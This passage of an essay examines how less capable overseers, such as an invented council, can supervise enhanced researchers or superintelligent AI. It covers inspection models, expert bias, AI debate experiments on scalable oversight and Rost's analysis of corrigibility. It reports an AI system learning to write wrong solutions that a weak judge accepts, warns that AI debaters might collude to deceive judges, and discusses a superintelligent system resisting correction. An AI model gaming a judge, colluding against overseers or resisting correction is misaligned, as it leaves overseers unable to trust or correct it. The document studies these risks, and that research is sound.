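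Consulting the enhanced would be easy if there were only 200 of them. If they later became a majority, however, they could use each review to rewrite the rules in their own favour, and the unenhanced could be outvoted even though they had a say. The constitution could guard against this by requiring a majority of each group for any change, but while there were only 200 enhanced people, 100 of them could block a reform that everyone else wanted.

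### Whether the overseers should be enhanced

An obvious way to narrow a capability gap is to enhance the overseers. Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, consider this for political leaders and conclude that it would not be enough. They give three reasons:

1. Enhanced candidates would have to win elections, and some evidence suggests that voters are put off by candidates more than about 20 IQ points cleverer than they are.
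2. Voters would still have to watch for corruption, which is itself demanding work.
3. Clever leaders would not make citizens trust one another or take part in public life.

The 20-point limit can't be very strict, because about 9% of people, presumably including many politicians, are already that far above average. But if it holds even roughly, highly enhanced people would find it harder to take over the council by winning seats. The need for watchful voters is a stronger reason, because it applies however the leaders are chosen.

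Jefferson and colleagues would rather see enhancement spread through the whole population, and they base their argument on a comparison with education. More informed citizens tend to be more tolerant and more likely to vote, and some studies suggest that education helps to cause this. Treatments that helped people learn might therefore make them better citizens, at least if they were also taught about politics. The argument is reasonable but speculative. Jefferson and colleagues acknowledge that people have taken methylphenidate for decades without any visible rise in civic virtue, which they attribute partly to the narrow purposes people have used it for.

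They also consider that an elite alone might be enhanced and use its political skill to help itself. They reply that political knowledge can't only help one group at the expense of others. If it did, making every group better informed would leave no group better off, but a better informed country would presumably be better run. This shows that an enhanced elite could do some good for others, for instance by campaigning for sounder economic policy, but not that the good would outweigh the harm, since the same elite could campaign for tax breaks.

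Enhanced scientists would also make discoveries faster, which would give voters harder questions to answer. Jefferson and colleagues treat this difficulty as a further reason to enhance the voters. It counts against Gordon and Ragonese's scheme, which would enhance researchers before the public.

If enhancement is unavailable or unwanted, a country could instead look for overseers with good judgement. Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, suggest how to recognise them. Calling people morally reliable if they usually give the right answers would require someone who already knew the answers, and one could then ask what made that person reliable. So Schaefer and Savulescu look at how people reason. Building on an early paper by the philosopher John Rawls, they list six capacities that should make good moral judgements more likely:

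1. Logical competence, such as noticing when one's own views conflict.
2. A clear understanding of moral concepts.
3. Knowledge of the relevant facts, and a good memory for them.
4. Willingness to change one's mind.
5. Empathy, in the sense of understanding what other people are going through.
6. Avoidance of bias, meaning the influence of irrelevant considerations.

They propose using these capacities as additional criteria for choosing ethics committee members, jurors and even politicians. A councillor deciding about treated seed would benefit from all six. For example, she would need to follow the toxicologists' argument and imagine what a failed harvest would mean for a farmer.

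Schaefer and Savulescu discuss the objection that good reasoning from bad assumptions leads to bad conclusions. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn thinks he ought to return his friend Jim to slavery, but feels too much sympathy to do it. A more logical Huck might have turned Jim in. Schaefer and Savulescu answer that empathy and better knowledge would also have undermined the racist beliefs behind slavery. They add that people who correct their inconsistencies should become more reliable, unless they systematically tend to correct them in the wrong direction.

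This second answer is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a councillor holds two beliefs that contradict each other, and exactly one of them is true. If she reverses one at random, she is equally likely to end up right about both or wrong about both, so on average she is still right about one. To do better, she needs evidence or empathy, so a test of logic alone would be a poor way to choose councillors.

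People would also dispute the tests. Officials could measure memory and logic fairly easily, but openness and empathy would be harder to measure in candidates who knew which answers would get them the job. Schaefer and Savulescu admit that some kinds of bias are controversial, such as giving priority to one's own country. Whoever set the pass mark would have a good deal of power over who governed. Training councillors after their election would be safer, because it can improve their judgement without turning anyone away. Enhancement could be offered on the same voluntary basis. A rule that all councillors must take a drug would exclude everyone who refused it, including people with a medical reason.

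### Who would oversee the overseers

Suppose the country enhanced all 15 councillors anyway, so that they could keep up with the researchers. The reasoning behind this leads to a regress:

1. Only people about as able as the researchers can judge the researchers' work.
2. The council has to judge that work, so its members must be enhanced.
3. By the same reasoning, unenhanced citizens cannot judge the work of an enhanced council.
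4. So the council needs another enhanced body above it, which needs another above that.

Widespread enhancement would end the regress by enabling citizens to judge the council themselves. But somebody would have to run the enhancement programme before citizens were ready to supervise it. A critic of moral enhancement, quoted in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, argues that it will be too dangerous without "an educated, empowered, and rights-respecting citizenry", and most likely unnecessary with one. Cognitive enhancement carries the same danger, since a government that nobody could restrain might misuse either kind. But having such a citizenry wouldn't make cognitive enhancement unnecessary, because decent and well-educated citizens could still be unable to follow what enhanced researchers were doing.

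Several bodies could also check one another, so that none is at the top. Parliament could dismiss the agency's board, the agency could inspect the laboratories, and courts could hear complaints about all of them. This is a good defence against corruption, because a dishonest official would have to deceive or bribe several institutions. It is much less useful against a radical gap in capability, because another body that can't follow the research adds nothing.

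Overseers don't need to be as capable as those they oversee when the gap between them is limited. Legislators, for example, supervise central bankers who know more about monetary policy than they do. This avoids a regress in which every overseer needs an equally capable overseer. Citizens overseeing a councillor have an even easier task, because they don't need to check a toxicology report to find out that she took money from a seed company, or that people fell ill after she promised safe seed.

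Enhancing the council would also shift the gap in ability to a worse place. The gap is now between the researchers and 15 paid councillors, who can work on oversight full time and hire help. If the councillors were enhanced, it would be between them and a million citizens, most of whom could spare a few hours a year at best. Citizens would have only 15 people to watch instead of 200, and the councillors' rivals for office would have a reason to expose them. These advantages probably wouldn't compensate enough, because the councillors would also have the power to give orders.

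### Rebuilding the invented council

The four bodies in the table have different strengths, so the country needn't rely on just one. It could keep the elected council to set research goals and approve dangerous projects, and add an agency of inspectors to support the council. The inspectors could include some enhanced people from outside the laboratories, as long as they worked in at least two separate teams that reported to the council independently. Two teams would find it harder than a single adviser to control the council's options, unless they colluded.

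A panel of about 100 citizens chosen by lot could advise on questions of value, such as how much risk of illness is acceptable in return for a bigger harvest. It should meet before the crop researchers apply to plant their treated seed, because otherwise they could frame the question to suit their product. When they applied, the inspectors would repeat the safety tests, and the council would compare the results with the level of risk the panel had accepted. A parliamentary committee would review the council's decisions once a year.

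This arrangement could let everyone blame someone else. If the seed made people ill, the council could blame the inspectors, the inspectors could blame the researchers, and the researchers could blame the panel that had accepted the risk. The law should therefore make the council responsible for every planting permit and make each councillor's vote public. Voters would then know which of the 15 councillors had approved the seed, even if they had never heard of the inspectors.

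## How less capable overseers can find out what they need to know

A councillor who will have to defend her vote on a planting permit wants to know whether the seed is safe, but the people who know most about it are the researchers applying for the permit. She could send inspectors, wait for farmers to complain, or question the researchers and decide how far to believe them. The theory of inspection suggests that she would fail to find out if the difference in ability between her and the researchers were large enough. The theory of expert advice is more encouraging, because it attributes the difficulty to conflicting interests rather than to differences in ability.

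### When inspection deters misconduct

Principals usually deal with what an agent knows and they don't by monitoring the agent and by rewarding or punishing it, as Gabison and Xian (2025) observe in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, a paper on who should pay when artificial agents cause harm. A small model shows what monitoring has to achieve. Let p be the chance that inspectors examine a project, d the chance that an inspection detects misconduct if there is any, F the penalty, and g what a researcher gains by misconduct. A researcher who simply compares the gain with the expected penalty will behave if

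p × d × F ≥ g.

Suppose a team could gain 10 by skipping a toxicity test, the penalty for getting caught is 100 in the same units, and inspectors examine one project in five. If they notice a skipped test 80% of the time when they examine a project, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16, which is more than the team would gain. If enhancement makes the team much better at inventing plausible results and detection falls to 30%, the expected penalty drops to 6, and the team benefits from skipping the test.

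The council could restore deterrence by inspecting one project in three or by raising the penalty to about 167, but neither is easy. If each of the 200 researchers runs one project, inspecting a third of them means about 67 inspections a year instead of 40. The agency's 50 inspectors have 80,000 hours a year in total, so the time for each inspection would fall from 2,000 hours to about 1,200. If detection fell in proportion, the extra inspections would not raise the chance of catching a violation. If detection fell below 10%, even inspecting every project would not deter the team at the original penalty. Raising the penalty works only up to a point, because people can't pay more than they own, and a superior agent might evade the penalty altogether.

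The formula also assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest team. If they wrongly penalize honest teams in a fraction f of inspections, honesty also carries a risk, and the condition becomes p × (d − f) × F ≥ g. With detection at 30% and false accusations at 10%, the left side is only 4. A radical capability gap would leave inspectors unable to tell fraud from honest work at all, so they would accuse both equally often. Then d would equal f, the left side would be zero, and no penalty, however large, would deter anyone.

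Several other assumptions could fail. The researcher has to know roughly how good the inspectors are, since a team that underestimates them will cheat anyway. She also has to care about the penalty. Gabison and Xian point out that a principal who wants to change an artificial agent's incentives must either understand what motivates it or assume that it responds to incentives as people do. The formula also covers only deliberate misconduct. If a team overlooks a toxin by mistake, there is no deliberate act to deter, so the council can only hope that somebody detects the mistake.

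The council would also need to know how often its inspectors miss faults. It could ask a trusted scientist to hide known faults in a few reports, then count how many the inspectors find. This test would probably overestimate how many faults they catch, because the hidden ones would be faults that an ordinary scientist could think of.

### Patrols and alarms

Inspectors look for problems whether or not anyone has reported them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called this "police patrol" oversight. They contrasted it with "fire alarm" oversight, in which a legislature sets up procedures for citizens and interest groups to report problems, and steps in when they do. They argued that fire alarms are more efficient for Congress because other people do much of the watching, and that a legislature that relies on them has not given up on oversight. Legal and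 political scholars have largely adopted the distinction, according to the Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication*.

Cost aside, fire alarms appeal to less capable overseers because the person who complains doesn't have to understand the research. A farmer whose sheep die after eating treated straw can report it without knowing any toxicology, and he would notice the deaths just as quickly if the researchers were much cleverer.

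But people complain only about harm they can see and connect to its cause. If the seed slightly raised the rate of a common cancer over 20 years, no patient could tell that the seed had made her ill. A clever team that wanted to cut corners would do so where the harm would be hard to notice or trace. Complaints also come too late when the harm is irreversible, as it might be if a new soil bacterium spread beyond the test fields. The council could therefore rely on complaints where harm would be quick, visible and reversible, and save its inspectors for the rest.

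The council would also have to decide which complaints to believe. A rival seed company might report illnesses that never happened. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a dispute between scholars who assume that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators and those who assume that oversight is enough to prevent this. Who is right depends on whether legislators learn from their oversight. One way to make complaints more informative is to make false ones harder to file, for instance by requiring a blood sample or a dead sheep with each one. The council would then receive fewer invented complaints, but probably also fewer genuine ones from people without the time or money to collect evidence.

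Someone also has to respond to the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) note that scholars know much more about the procedures for controlling agencies than about why individual legislators decide to intervene, even though the procedures sometimes depend on legislators intervening. On the invented council, a complaint about seed might go unread because no councillor's voters live near the fields.

### Whether legislators can use what they learn

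*Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023), an exploratory study, found that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) likewise report that congressional committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, and add that committees and their chairs can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents. A count of hearings therefore measures effort but is weak evidence of whether the members understood the answers.

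A better test is whether legislators can write rules detailed enough to constrain experts. *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), by John Huber and Charles Shipan, examines this partly by comparing American states' laws on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Huber and Shipan measured a law's detail by its length and a legislature's capacity by its members' pay, since better-paid members can afford to do the job full-time. Among legislatures that disagreed with the executive, those with more capacity tended to write more detailed laws. Hall and Miler cite the book among research showing that legislators use specific laws to limit officials' discretion when they doubt that officials will comply.

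This is encouraging for a council of 15 full-time members with staff, because it suggests that time and help make a difference even when the other side knows more. But a long law can be badly informed, and a councillor can only forbid what she has thought of, which is a serious handicap against people who think of more. She would do better to write rules about results, such as "Report any rise in hospital admissions within 20 kilometres of a treated field", which she can write without knowing what the researchers put in the seed.

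### What a biased expert will reveal

The simplest way to learn about the seed is to ask the researchers, who will tell the truth when it is in their interest. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a better-informed adviser will reveal when she and her listener want somewhat different things. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture introduces the problem with job applicants, who all say yes when asked whether they would be good employees, so the employer learns nothing from the answer. A listener can learn something from an adviser when their interests partly match.

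Suppose a council must decide what share of farmland to plant with treated seed, and considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely to be best. A crop researcher knows the best share, but she always wants the council to plant somewhat more because she is proud of her seed. The difference, as a fraction of all farmland, is her bias, b. The council's loss is the square of the difference between the share planted and the best share, and the researcher's loss is the square of the difference between the share planted and the share she prefers.

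If the council believed any exact figure she gave, she would add b to it. The council would expect this and subtract b, so she would add more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. Vague statements can still be credible. If b is 12.5 percentage points, she can say either "a little", meaning that the right share is below 25%, or "a lot", meaning that it is above. The council then plants the middle of that range, which is 12.5% or 62.5%. If the right share is 20%, she would like 32.5%, which is 20 points from 12.5% and 30 from 62.5%, so she truthfully says "a little". If the right share is 30%, she would like 42.5%, which is closer to 62.5%, so she truthfully says "a lot".

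In general, the number of messages the council can usefully tell apart is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. The last column shows the council's typical error as a root mean square, in percentage points of farmland.

| Bias b | Useful messages | What she can credibly report | Council's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | The exact share | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | Below 13%, 13–47%, or above 47% | 13 |
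| 0.125 | 2 | Below 25%, or above 25% | 19 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | Nothing | 29 |

These are the best cases. She and the council could also settle into a pattern where she says whatever she likes and they ignore her.

The formula includes the adviser's bias but not her ability. In this model, information is lost because the adviser's interests differ from the council's, and her superior knowledge does no harm. An adviser who wanted exactly what the council wanted would tell it everything, however much more she knew. This suggests that the council should worry about who owns the patent on the seed at least as much as about how intelligent its advisers are.

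But the model assumes that the council knows how biased the adviser is, what the full range of possible answers is, and what to do once it hears one. A real council might not. If it thought her bias was 0.05 when it was 0.25, it would treat her statements as informative when they were mostly attempts to sway it. Even an unbiased adviser could fail to inform councillors who didn't understand her. Under a radical gap they would have trouble judging both her motives and her arguments, so the formula's encouraging result applies mainly to bounded gaps.

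Some of the model's other assumptions are false in ways that help the council. One is that nobody can check what the adviser says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with older models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, because their claims can be checked. The council can then learn from silence. Suppose every seed has a safety score from 1 to 10 on a certificate that anyone can check. A team with a 10 will show it. The council can then infer that a silent team has at most a 9, so teams with a 9 will show theirs too, and so on down until only a team with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing its score. This works only if the council knows that the certificate exists and can read it.

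The model also assumes that the adviser already has her information. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) considers an expert who has to work to get it, and precise knowledge takes more work than rough knowledge. She then passes on everything she knows, because she would not have worked to learn something she meant to hide. But a researcher who would rather not report a side effect could avoid testing for it and still answer every question from a council honestly. The council would have to specify the tests itself, which is harder the less it understands.

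### Two debaters and a weaker judge

A council that distrusts one expert can ask another to challenge the first one's claims. AI researchers have been testing a version of this, called debate, because they expect to need it for systems that outperform the people checking them. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less capable person or AI system judges between them. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for a single answer and the judge can often question it.

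There is some evidence that people can benefit from help they can't fully trust. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people work on difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

The best-known debate experiment is Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. The consultant argued for the wrong answer in half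 of its sessions, so a judge who always believed it would also have scored 50%.

Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another system rated most convincing. More persuasive systems made the judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points to a likely reason from earlier experiments with human judges. Many of those judges' mistakes happened because a lone consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate has a strong incentive to bring up.

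These judges lacked information more than ability, since most people could have answered the questions if they had read the stories. Software marked which quotations were genuine, and the experimenters told the judges to trust only those. The council would be in a similar position if two teams argued over laboratory records that its inspectors could look up, but not if they argued over a proof that no inspector could follow.

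In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried to come closer to testing a gap in ability. They used AI systems of varying strength as judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and science. Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets when the experimenters assigned the consultant its answer at random. Judges also did better with debate than alone when only the debaters could read the source text, but debate gave them little or no advantage when they had the same information as the debaters. The comparison with judges answering alone matters more for the council, because it can always ignore the experts and decide for itself.

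In a more realistic test from the same experiments, the consultant chose which answer to defend. Judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When the consultant had an opponent, judges were somewhat less likely to accept its correct answers and much better at rejecting its wrong ones. This is probably a good trade-off for a planting permit, because a council that wrongly rejects a safe seed can approve it next year, but it can't take back a poisonous seed that has been planted.

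*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how well humans and AI systems argued for true and false claims. True claims had less of an advantage over false ones when an AI system was arguing, and the paper suggests that the advantage may shrink further as systems become more persuasive. People who were unsure of the answer were as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth. This fits what Khan and colleagues found with a single consultant. It doesn't refute their result for debates, because nobody in this study argued the other side.

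### What happens as the gap widens

Debate would be of little use for overseeing greatly enhanced people if it only worked when the judge was nearly as able as the debaters. Experiments since 2025 have varied the gap in ability between judge and debaters more systematically, though mostly with AI judges.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used the Elo system from chess to rate AI systems in debates, where one debater defends the right answer to a question and the other defends the wrong one before a judge. On one set of questions, more capable systems were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. Debaters' results would also stay flat if both sides improved together, so this finding does not establish that judges can keep up with more capable debaters. On another set of questions, capability made little difference in either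 role.

Engels and colleagues then used these results to model a chain of overseers, in which a trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. For debate, they estimated a 51.7% chance that the whole chain would succeed across a 400-point gap, and a lower chance for stronger systems. That figure is the chance that every link holds, not the accuracy of any one judge. Three links that each held 80% of the time would give about the same result. If a country tried to avoid the regress of overseers by enhancing each body slightly more than the last, its chance of success would likewise be the product of the chances at each link.

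The size of the capability gap is a poor predictor of whether debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI system proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge then marked the answer right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than most because the proposer did not have to defend an answer it considered false. Adding a critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two.

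In one of the successful pairings, the stronger system could solve 62.5% of the problems alone and the judge only 12.5%. In another, the two were 8.5 points apart. The failures were 8.7 and 13.2 points apart. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked less once they had a critic. One judge checked the answer in 67–82% of the cases reviewed without a critic, and in only 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and since both conditions were missing from the same pairings, it is unclear which matters more. But failing to check is a familiar human fault, and a council could guard against it by making inspectors repeat at least one of the critic's tests before they write anything down.

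Elasky and colleagues also found that the benefit came from a single critique, and that further rounds of rebuttal changed almost nothing. A council that stopped after one critique would save a lot of time.

Very weak judges may need a format other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step, and the judge assesses the agreement they reach. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. The comparison used only one pair of advisers. The results also suggest a trade-off, since the weakest judges gain the most from being given a consensus but are the least able to notice if it is false.

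A judge also has to stay reliable when agents learn to exploit its mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI system on competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker, unchanging judge accepted its solution. The system soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When they also trained it to criticise its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. The difference at the peak is small, but the later fall in accuracy is more worrying because overseers without an answer key would not know that it had begun.

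An even weaker judge was persuaded by wrong solutions sooner, but an extra round of argument made up for this. Before the experimenters imposed a word limit, the critic almost always won by writing at great length, whether or not the solution was wrong. Enhanced researchers who have dealt with the same 15 councillors for years would also have learned what impresses them, which is another reason to replace a third of the council every two years.

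### When the judges are people

Most of these judges were AI systems, and citizens and councillors may behave differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for roughly half to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, then either read a debate between two copies of a strong AI system or questioned a single copy, and chose again.

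Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Among those who questioned a single adviser, it barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%, although they became more confident. The improvement with debate is probably real, but 57.6% is modest when guessing would give 50%, and it is too low for a council to rely on when approving seeds. With about 100 people in each condition, the nine-point difference between the two final figures could be due to chance.

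Voting helped. When Carro and colleagues combined individual judgements into group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and to 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Discussion afterwards did not improve accuracy further. More confident judgements were also more likely to be right. Of all the people who read a debate, 61.3% were right, compared with 75% of the judgements made with at least 85% confidence, which were only about a quarter of the total. The council could therefore vote before discussing a case, act on the verdicts its members were sure of, and send the others back for more tests.

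The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised one judge's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of a much smaller judge from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels made up of copies of the same system, members in the minority gave up their view more often when it was correct than when it was incorrect. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different systems improved through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. If the council used AI systems to help it judge, it would need several different ones, for the same reason it wanted two separate teams of inspectors.

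Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap is neither very small nor very large. But the questions in their experiment were simple matters of fact, which were difficult because the judges had not heard of the subject. Experiments of this kind can also only cover questions that people can already settle, because somebody has to know the right answers to score the judges.

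### A critic for the seed

The council could pay a second enhanced team to criticize the crop researchers' application once, in writing and within a word limit. The critics would need to be better than the inspectors at finding faults, and the inspectors would have to test the critics' claims. If the critics raised detection from the 30% in the earlier example to 50%, the expected penalty would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, just enough to deter the researchers.

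Critics who earned a bonus for every fault would be tempted to invent some. If invented faults led inspectors to penalize honest teams in 10% of inspections, the detection rate would have to reach 60% to have the same effect. Paying only for faults the inspectors confirm would reduce the temptation, but would also discourage critics from reporting faults the inspectors were unlikely to understand.

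The critics might also go easy on the crop researchers. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other. Two teams of enhanced people might fail to expose each other even without conspiring, because both might sincerely believe that the council interferes too much, or they might have trained together and share the same blind spots. If both teams said the seed was safe, the council could not tell whether they were right, and it would depend on the farmers to find out if they were wrong.

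## Whether overseers could correct or dismiss a more capable agent

Suppose the inspectors find out in time that the treated seed is poisonous. The council still has to stop the planting, and perhaps dismiss the team, whether or not the researchers agree. Legislators can correct or dismiss ordinary experts by changing their mandate, cutting their budget or appointing someone else. Rost argues that these remedies work because governors and the governed have roughly equal mental abilities. He thinks theories of government have never had to state this assumption because it has always been true.

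Rost, who directs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, wrote the paper alone and released it as a preprint in April 2026. It presents arguments and historical cases but no measurements.

### Six tests

Rost imagines an artificial system that is far more capable than any person or institution and has a limited public role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. National and local governments keep every power they haven't handed over. They can suspend, replace or abolish the system, and they must periodically renew its authority. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so malice can't explain the failures he finds. He applies six tests drawn from political theory and AI research.

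| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Not if they can't follow its reasoning | Requires new theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers see its conduct, question it and impose sanctions? | All three weaken together | Contingent |
| Corrigibility | Will it accept correction or shutdown? | Nobody knows how to guarantee this | Contingent, but contested |
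| Non-domination | Can people control its power to interfere in their lives? | Only on paper | Requires new theory |
| Limited scope | Does it leave other matters to other bodies? | Its mandate tends to grow | Open to better design |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it fails? | Everything depends on one system | Open to better design |

A contingent failure is one that technical progress might remove, for instance by giving overseers better tools for reading an AI system's internal workings. Political theorists already know what kinds of institution might help with failures that better design could fix, but they don't yet know what would count as success where a failure requires new theory. For example, nobody has explained what it would mean to contest a decision that none of the objectors could understand.

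Some of this sorting is uncertain. Rost acknowledges that "contingent" may understate how the parts of accountability weaken together. He also says that the failure of legitimacy would count as contingent if people proved able to follow the system's reasoning with the right tools.

### How legislators correct central banks

Rost's main example of successful oversight is the central bank, and Britain's shows that correction depends on a narrow mandate and a target that non-experts can check. By law, the Bank of England must maintain price stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy. The government sets an inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank's governor has to explain any miss of more than a percentage point in an open letter. A member of parliament can compare inflation with the target to see whether the Bank has missed it, without knowing how interest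 rates affect prices.

The government also relies on experts it appoints. It chooses four outside members for the nine-member committee that sets interest rates, and the 1998 Act that created the committee requires them to have relevant knowledge and experience, according to the Bank of England. A Treasury observer can attend and speak at the committee's meetings but can't vote.

Finally, ministers can take back control. Under the Act's *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), the Treasury can give the Bank orders in "extreme economic circumstances". An order lapses unless both Houses of Parliament approve it within 28 days, and it ends after three months even if they do.

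High inflation tested this system in 2022. The rate reached 11.1%, according to Bloomberg News' *UK Lawmakers Urge 5-Yearly BOE Review After Inflation ‘Errors’*. The Bank had clearly missed its target, but it was harder to say whose fault that was. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023) blamed the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, but also errors by the Bank, including reliance on inadequate forecasting models. The Bank denied having been too slow. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the American central bank, took on an outside review of the Bank of England's forecasting.

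The overseers could see from the published number that something had gone wrong, but they needed an expert of the Bank's own standard, Bernanke, to find out why. Under a radical gap, they would still have the number, but no expert as capable as the agent to investigate it.

The law can also limit an elected leader's power to dismiss an expert. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". That means neglect of duty or malfeasance, according to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026). In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, over alleged mortgage fraud. She denies the allegation and says he wanted to punish her for her decisions on interest rates. In June 2026 the Supreme Court let her stay while her lawsuit continues. The chief justice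 wrote that Trump had denied her the procedural protections she needed to dispute the charges, according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026). On the same day, the court allowed him to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a cause.

A council that could dismiss researchers at will could use that power however much more capable they were, because it wouldn't have to understand their work. But it might dismiss the wrong people, and researchers who feared for their jobs might tell it only what it wanted to hear. If the council had to show cause, it would need evidence of something like fraud or neglect, which a court can often assess. Researchers who were honest and diligent but wrong would then keep their jobs until their terms ended.

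### Roman dictators and emergency powers

In an extreme emergency, the Roman Senate could arrange for one man to take nearly complete power as dictator. He had to give it up within six months and was meant to preserve the constitution, not change it. The traditional example is Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because the dictator was not overwhelmingly more capable than everyone else, because Roman society expected him to step down, and because he would have suffered for refusing.

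These conditions didn't last. Sulla and Julius Caesar both marched on Rome with an army and later held the dictatorship without the six-month limit. They used soldiers to get around the rules, and nothing suggests that they were too clever for the senators to understand. The Roman case is therefore evidence about agents who have more power than their overseers. That is different from having more ability, since two hundred brilliant crop scientists might have a great deal of ability and no soldiers.

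Rost draws on legal scholars who argue that modern emergency powers have a similar weakness, because states have better ways of handing power over than of getting it back. The British reserve power is a sensible answer because the order lapses unless Parliament acts, so nobody has to prove that the emergency is over.

Courts can also help. The Irish Times' *US supreme court blocks Donald Trump from sacking Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court ruled earlier that year that the president could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs. The judges had to decide what the law allowed, not whether tariffs were good for the economy. Similarly, a court with no knowledge of toxicology could decide whether the researchers had planted outside their permitted fields. It would still depend on officials to carry out its ruling.

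### Whether the agent would accept correction

Corrigibility is an agent's acceptance of correction, new instructions or shutdown by those entitled to order them. A corrigible superintelligent system would be accepting limits that it could overcome, which Rost finds paradoxical. He considers three ways it might happen:

1. The system sincerely wants to accept correction. But making a system reliably want what its designers intend is itself an unsolved problem.
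2. Its design makes resistance impossible, however capable it is. Nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system of that ability.
3. It isn't capable enough to resist. Rost rules this out because he has assumed that the system far surpasses everyone.

He adds that a system might accept correction because it has worked out for itself that it governs better when people trust it. Its acceptance would be fragile, because that reason would weaken once the system could govern well without their trust.

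The third possibility deserves more attention than Rost gives it, at least where the agents are people. Being good at reasoning doesn't make someone good at resisting correction or dismissal. A toxicologist who knows far more toxicology than the council still can't stop it from cancelling her building pass. Rost's assumption is more plausible for a system that is better than everyone at everything, including persuasion and breaking into computers, but there is little evidence about such systems either way. Reed, summarising an interview about AI companies' safety plans, notes that all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects.

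### Hidden reasoning and reasoning nobody could follow

Secrecy, as in the *Loomis* case, is a less serious problem than reasoning that nobody could follow even if they saw all of it. Rost contrasts such reasoning with a judge's 200-page opinion, which is difficult but which any diligent reader can understand because judge and reader have the same kind of mind. A superintelligent system might use steps that no human mind can follow. Limiting it to reasoning that people understand would remove the advantage that made it worth consulting.

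A system whose reasons citizens can't assess, and so can't accept or reject, may still satisfy public reason, which has never required every citizen to follow every argument. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) explains that the philosopher John Rawls allowed governments to appeal to "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". Most people who accept a vaccine, for example, could not check the trials themselves.

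Relying on scientific consensus helps overseers judge the work of enhanced researchers as long as other scientists can check it. It helps much less if nobody can, because scientists reach consensus by testing one another's arguments. They could still agree that a system they didn't understand had usually been right, but they would be judging its record without being able to assess its reasoning.

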